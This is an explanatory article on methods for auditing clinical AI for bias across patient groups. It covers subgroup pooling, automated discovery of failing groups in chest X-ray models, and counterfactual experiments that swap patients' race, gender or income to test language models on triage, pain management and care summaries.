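A statistician can make an estimate for a small group more stable by combining it with results from related groups, a method called *partial pooling*. The weight on the group's own result is

*τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²)

where *τ* is how much the true rates vary between related groups and *s* is the chance error in this group's result. Suppose a tool finds 80% of ill patients on average across related groups, and the true rates vary with a standard deviation of five points. In one small group it finds 30 of 50 ill patients, or 60%. The chance error is about 5.7 points, so the group's own result gets a weight of 0.44 and the pooled estimate is 71%. With 1,000 ill patients, the weight would be 0.94 and the estimate 61%.

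Pooling related groups reduces false alarms but can hide a real failure. If the true figure is 60%, the pooled estimate makes the tool look 11 points better than it is. The choice of groups also matters. Pooling Brazilian patients in Boston with other White patients would pull their results toward those of a group they often did not resemble.

Combining data from several hospitals to get a larger sample can also hide gaps between groups. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2025), an audit of a model that outlines breast tumors on scans, found that ethnic gaps within individual data sources disappeared when the researchers pooled the sources.

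The crudest way to handle small patient groups is to merge them into "other". *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes four models that predicted which patients would return to the hospital after bowel cancer surgery. The models passed a fairness test for Black patients compared with White patients and failed it only for the "Other" category, which held less than 6% of patients. A hospital can do little with that result because it does not know who these patients are. Synthetic patients can make a small test group larger, but they also introduce errors.

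Small groups also create a privacy risk. If a hospital reports that one Cuban woman over 80 came in with hepatitis, her neighbors may be able to identify her. For this reason, Movva and colleagues left out diagnoses that appeared fewer than ten times in a fine group. Hiding one number is often not enough. If a table gives a total of 40 patients and shows groups of 25 and 12, anyone can calculate that the missing group has three, so the hospital has to hide a second number too. These rules protect patients, but they remove the small groups that an audit by fine categories is meant to reveal. A hospital can avoid this by letting approved researchers analyze the full data in a secure system and publish only results that are safe to share.

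### Finding failing groups automatically

All these methods require someone to decide in advance which groups to check. Researchers have also tried using software to find the groups in which a model fails. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues did this in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (October 2026) for a model that detects an enlarged heart, using 223,228 chest X-rays.

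Researchers used CLIP, a general image model, to turn each X-ray into a numerical representation. Software then sorted the X-rays into 15 groups with similar representations and similar predictions from a heart model. The heart model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded information such as sex, age, race, the angle of the X-ray and other findings.

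The method itself produces part of that wider range. In the worst group, the model classified nearly every patient as ill, so it correctly identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. Because the software sorts X-rays partly by the model's predictions, it will tend to produce groups like this even when the model is fairly good. The share of X-rays showing disease also varied between groups, from 8% to 61%. AUROC is less sensitive to both problems, and only one group's AUROC differed significantly from that of the rest of the data.

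Some of the groups were still informative. One consisted largely of men with a high body mass index, and the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in that group. Another contained many patients with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on ill and healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on the 200 X-rays with known pacemakers. With so few X-rays, the gain could be due to chance. Ethnicity explained little of the grouping, as only Pacific Islander patients were clearly overrepresented in any group. Most groups reflected differences in how staff had taken the X-ray, which fits Alloula and colleagues' finding that such differences separate images more than race does.

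Patient groups found by software need more checking than groups people chose beforehand, because a long enough search will find some set of patients for whom a model did badly by chance. Bissoto and colleagues found their groups in one set of X-rays, measured performance in another, and corrected for the number of comparisons. They also planted two artificial marks in a copy of the data, and the method correctly separated all four combinations of marks. They compared the real groups with the recorded information to learn what the members of each had in common. Several groups remained partly or wholly unexplained, and for these they recommend that experts examine the images. When they replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, they found gaps of similar size but partly different groups, so a hospital should not treat any one set of groups as the true list of failures.

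Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) set stricter rules in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* Their software groups patients by whatever predicts the outcome, without looking at the model's errors, and the researchers test the groups on separate patients. Each group needs at least 100 cases and, for a yes-or-no outcome, at least ten expected cases with the outcome and ten without. They report smaller groups as untested and never merge them to reach the minimum. They also warn that finding no error in a group does not show that the model is safe for that group, since the interval may be wide.

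They tried this on artificial data modeled on the patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, after converting the cost-based score into a predicted number of chronic illnesses. The average prediction was 1.35 illnesses, close to the actual 1.36, but it was 0.78 too low in the sickest third of the data and too high in the four healthier groups. The sickest group held 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of White patients' records, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it. The low predictions in the sickest group call for correcting the score for all very sick patients. The remaining gap means that the score misestimates illness in Black patients even when they resemble White patients in what predicts illness.

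### Are ethnic categories worth using?

A more basic objection is that ethnic categories are social conventions, so dividing them more finely may give a false impression of precision. *The Social Construction of Categorical Data* argues that the categories in datasets reflect choices by the people who designed them, and that models tend to work best for people close to the average of their category. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that people describe their race differently at different times and in different settings. They followed census guidelines and counted Brazilian and Portuguese patients as White and not Hispanic, a classification some scholars dispute.

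The same group label can also cover different people in different countries. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested equations that adjust for race. In British data, the adjustment cut the average error for Asian people by 23% to 48%, depending on what else the equation included. In American data, it raised the error by 2% to 19%. One likely reason is that "Asian" in Britain mostly refers to people with roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, while the American category includes many more people of Chinese, Filipino, Korean and Vietnamese descent. If the adjustment reflected a fixed biological trait of "Asian" people, it should have worked in both countries.

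Differences between fine groups can also be mistaken for biological differences. Korean patients at a Boston hospital were diagnosed with alcohol abuse about 3.5 times as often as other Asian patients. This could reflect drinking habits, but it could also reflect which Korean residents use that hospital or which patients doctors ask about alcohol.

Unequal treatment follows racial categories whether or not they have any biological meaning. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* notes that patients from marginalized groups may receive different care for similar symptoms. If doctors take patients' pain less seriously because the patients look Black, a hospital that does not record race cannot detect the pattern. A hospital can record race for this purpose without assuming that it explains a patient's illness.

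This reply also affects how fine the categories should be. A doctor may not know whether a patient is Dominican or Salvadoran, but will notice that the patient speaks Spanish. Broad categories may therefore be enough to detect some kinds of unequal treatment, while detecting differences in disease often requires finer ones. Some of the scholars Movva and colleagues cite want records to distinguish how patients identify themselves from how others see them, since the two can differ and only the second is visible to a prejudiced clinician. Where a hospital can measure the relevant trait directly, such as skin tone for a pulse oximeter or the need for an interpreter, that measurement will usually be more useful than any ethnic category.

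## Experiments that change only the patient's group in a written case

Researchers who compare patient records can't be certain that two patients were equally ill. They can avoid this problem by writing a case themselves, making copies that differ only in the patient's stated group, and asking for a decision on each. For example, a 38-year-old with sudden pain in the side and blood in the urine might be a White man in one copy and a Black woman in another, with the same pulse and blood pressure in both. If the decisions differ consistently, the changed words must be the cause.

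Most recent experiments of this kind test language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. A shortage of data is a less obvious explanation for bias in these models than in one trained on a single hospital's scans. TechTarget notes that they learn from large parts of the internet, which contain plenty of text about women and Black patients. But some of that text repeats stereotypes or describes unequal care as normal, and adding more text like that would not help. Developers then train the models further to give answers that people approve of, which may suppress a bias or reverse it.

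### Emergency patients with 32 backgrounds

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one of the largest of these experiments in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a later study of emergency triage, notes that half of the cases were real and half synthetic. The models produced over 1.7 million recommendations, about six for each combination of model, case and background. These covered how urgently to see the patient, which tests to order, how to treat the problem and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

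The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other groups. They more often recommended CT or MRI scans for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for patients with low incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences.

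More care was not necessarily better. A gay man with a broken wrist gains nothing from an unnecessary mental health assessment, and it may affect how staff see him. The gap in scans is harder to interpret, because the models may have recommended too many for rich patients, too few for poor ones, or both. The six- to sevenfold difference in mental health assessments doesn't show how common the recommendations were. If the models recommended an assessment for 1% of other patients, they would have recommended one for 6% to 7% of LGBTQIA+ patients.

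Other experiments have also found differences, though not always the same ones. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. One model, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication and more often recommended transferring uninsured patients. The systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 15 of 16 studies of gender bias (93.7%) found it. That figure is weak evidence about treatment because the review also counts studies of other tasks, including one in which GPT-3.5 described men as more assertive than women in letters of recommendation.

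### How often a model changes its answer for no reason

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when its settings are meant to make it consistent. Researchers therefore need to know how often this happens before they attribute a changed answer to the patient's group.

Young and Matthews built their cases from real visits to a Boston emergency department, using each patient's age, main complaint, vital signs and medicines. They added an invented first name and made a second version of each case with a different gender and name. Five models then gave each case an urgency score from 1 to 5, with 1 the most urgent. The table shows the results for 9,346 pairs. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the published rates and ratios:

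| Model | Scores differ | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Scores differ with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

The researchers treated any rate above 5% in the second column as evidence that gender affected the scores, but the last column gives reason to doubt this. Once the name, age and gender are removed, both versions of a case should be the same text, so any remaining disagreement is probably due to the model's own inconsistency. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, disagreement was about as common as before or more common, so their overall rates are poor evidence of gender bias. Gemini's results are clearer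 evidence, because its disagreements almost disappeared and it changed only 2 of 499 scores when the researchers asked it the same questions twice.

The direction of the changes is more informative. If the changes were random, DeepSeek should rate the woman less urgent about as often as the man, and it did once the personal details were removed. With those details included, it rated the woman less urgent more than twice as often as the man. For chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10.

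The researchers also changed DeepSeek's cases one detail at a time. When they replaced a name with another typical of the same race and gender, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, 9.9% of the scores changed, but in no particular direction. When they kept the name and changed only the gender, the score changes again disadvantaged women. So the stated gender seems to have influenced DeepSeek's scores more than the name did.

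These models showed a different pattern of bias from the one found in human care. Young and Matthews cite research on heart attacks in which the gap in deaths between women and men was widest among younger patients. Gemini's scores disadvantaged women mainly among patients over 65 and slightly favored them among those under 45. Gemini's scores cover all complaints, so the comparison with heart attacks is rough.

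Telling a model to ignore demographics did not reliably help. It brought Gemini's scores for women and men closer to balance with no loss of accuracy, but barely changed DeepSeek's bias against women. With the same instruction, the share of pairs with different scores rose from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano.

A model's reasoning can also change with the patient's group even when its answer stays the same. In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made three versions of each of about 23,000 medical questions, changing only the pronouns, and compared GPT-4.1's explanations. In some cases, its reasoning changed with the pronoun.

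### Little difference in pain ratings

Rambachan and Fang found that Black hospital patients received smaller doses of opioids than comparable White patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) looked for a similar gap in 17 language models, running some with several settings.

The main test used 50 cases written by a clinician. The researchers repeated each case with the patient as a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. One version stated the patient's group directly, and another suggested it with a first name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid, and at what dose. The researchers then compared the results for each group with those for White men in the same case.

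They also used six shorter cases and collected 58,080 answers in all. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. A small study can fail to find a difference that exists, so the researchers checked how large a difference their data could rule out. In 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings on the clinician's cases, they could rule out a gap of more than a quarter of a point.

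The evidence on opioids was less precise. In 229 of 238 comparisons, the researchers could rule out a gap of more than ten percentage points in how often a model offered any opioid. Under a less strict correction, applied to each model separately, six differences in pain ratings or opioid offers were significant, and all favored Black patients. For example, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned before answering, it offered opioids to Black men about ten percentage points more often than to White men. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained the models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, but did not test this.

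Some of the tests could not have revealed much bias. About half of the model versions offered an opioid to nearly every White man, so they could hardly offer one more often to anyone else. The clinician's recommended answer was a low dose of an opioid in all 50 cases, so the experiment could not show whether a model refuses opioids to patients who should not get them. In a pilot, the case included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models repeated it in 61% to 100% of their answers. A study that used such cases would find equal ratings across groups without testing the models' judgment.

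The choice of names also affected the results. One model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Most of that difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker, which averaged 7.67. The other, Todd Walsh, averaged 7.77, within the range for the other groups. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker to represent White men, they could have mistaken a reaction to one name for racial bias.

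The result is consistent with an earlier study by Cameron Young and colleagues, in which race and sex did not affect the pain ratings or opioid advice of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that Qwen suggested less pain medication for women, because no Qwen model in the later experiment showed a significant difference.

The conflict with Omar and colleagues' results may be smaller than it looks. Several of their largest differences concerned homelessness, income and sexual orientation, which the pain experiment did not vary. Young and Matthews also cite a triage study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues in which homelessness, substance use and a psychiatric history led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. Newer models may also have improved, but these studies differ in too many ways to show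 that. The pain experiment included Beam, an open-weight model from October 2026, but its three proprietary models were small and dated from 2025.

### Gender in summaries of care records

Language models also summarize records for staff who have no time to read them in full. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested such summaries for gender bias, using real descriptions of 617 older people's needs written by social workers in London. Rickman used a language model to make a male and a female version of each description and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. Four models then summarized both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

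Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, showed no significant difference between men and women. Google's Gemma, from the same year, did. These are some of the words it used at different rates, although the original texts used them equally often for both:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All terms for physical health | 15,065 | 14,391 |
| All terms for mental health | 3,623 | 3,351 |
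| "Unable" | 373 | 276 |
| "Complex" | 167 | 105 |
| "Disabled" | 18 | 1 |

The overall gap in physical health terms was only about 5%, but some individual summaries differed greatly. In one pair, the man had gone to the hospital after a fall and been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's summary mentioned the fall and "subsequent health complications". In another, the man could not "access the community", while the woman managed her daily activities "despite her mobility issues and memory problems".

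Rickman checked whether the models were inventing illnesses for men. Only 18 medical terms across all the summaries did not appear in the original text, so the gap mostly came from leaving out women's problems. A social worker who read only these summaries might decide that the man needed more help. Checking whether each statement in a summary was true would not reveal this, because a vague summary can be accurate.

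The experiment did not test what social workers would do with the summaries. It also left out texts that made no sense with the gender changed, such as those about a mastectomy, and texts that mentioned domestic violence. Gender may matter most in those texts. Both of the newer models were small and have since been replaced, so the results are more useful as evidence that models differ than as a guide to which one to buy.

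### Invented patients and human clinicians

Researchers have long run similar experiments on clinicians. A clinician who sees the same case twice with only the patient's race changed will guess the purpose of the study, so each clinician usually sees one version of a case or several different cases. This makes the experiments much smaller than those on language models, which can answer the same question thousands of times without remembering it.

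In *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, clinicians assessed the same illness in a White man and a Black woman. Their diagnoses were about equally accurate for both patients. But they recommended the correct next step, immediate referral to the emergency department, in 22% of answers for the man and 14% for the woman. Race and gender changed together, so the result can't show which mattered. Most recommendations were wrong for both patients, so treating them equally would not by itself have ensured good care.

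Other results are mixed. The review *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals* describes a study in which doctors were less willing to discuss an HIV prevention drug with a Black patient because they expected the patient not to take it reliably. In another study, a patient's weight and sex made no difference to treatment decisions, but family doctors expected obese men to be less cooperative and were less likely to suggest a headache diary to them. In an experiment on back pain that Young and Matthews cite, only female clinicians favored antidepressants and mental health referrals more strongly for women than for men.

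Doctors who know they are in a study may also be more careful than usual. Fiscella, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race*, avoided some of this by sending Black and White actors to 96 doctors without telling them which patients were actors. All the actors described uncontrolled bone pain from advanced lung cancer. Using actors comes closer to ordinary care than a written case, but it is slow and expensive, and an actor cannot fake a broken leg or an abnormal blood test.

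These studies differ in their cases, groups and decisions, so comparing them can't show how models rank against clinicians. A fair comparison would give both the same cases under the same conditions.

### Equal wording and equal illness

Two patients with the same written symptoms can have different risks. Suppose that 10% of men and 5% of women of a certain age who arrive with chest pain are having a heart attack, and that the details in the case triple the odds for both. The man's risk is then 25% and the woman's about 14%, so a model could be right to give the man a more urgent score. But if the 5% comes from records in which doctors missed many women's heart attacks, giving the woman a less urgent score would repeat their mistake. The experiment shows that gender changed the score, but researchers need outside evidence to decide whether it should have.

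Social details can matter for medical reasons too. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one phrase at a time to a case, for example saying that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance. An interpreter takes time to arrange, so needing one is a practical reason to plan the visit differently, but a lack of insurance does not make anyone less ill. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) compares a patient who arrived within ten minutes of the first symptoms with one who lives over an hour away and was delayed. That delay affects which stroke treatments are still possible, so the two patients should not always get the same answer.

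Changing only the group label in a written case also misses much of how real patients' records differ. Doctors' notes rarely begin with the patient's race, but they may suggest it through an address, the patient's own words or the doctor's choice of adjectives. These experiments give every patient an equally complete record, so a model that treats groups equally in them may still do worse for patients whose real records are sparse.

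Results for one version of a model may not hold for another. Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often when Young and Matthews ran it through an online service than when they ran a compressed copy on their own computer. Across models, the rate for the same White male patients ranged from 6% to 93%. For these cases, a hospital's choice of model could affect a patient's dose far more than the patient's race would. In the triage study, Gemini put 93% of patients in the most urgent category when asked to reason step by step, which would make its scores useless.

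A model's answer affects a patient only if someone acts on it. A triage nurse can see that a patient is pale or struggling to breathe, which the written cases leave out, and may overrule the model. But nurses may not reliably correct the model's errors, since doctors did little to correct the program that used cost to find the sickest patients. A hospital could test this by showing nurses the model's score for a random half of patients, then comparing how long women and men with similar symptoms waited in each half.
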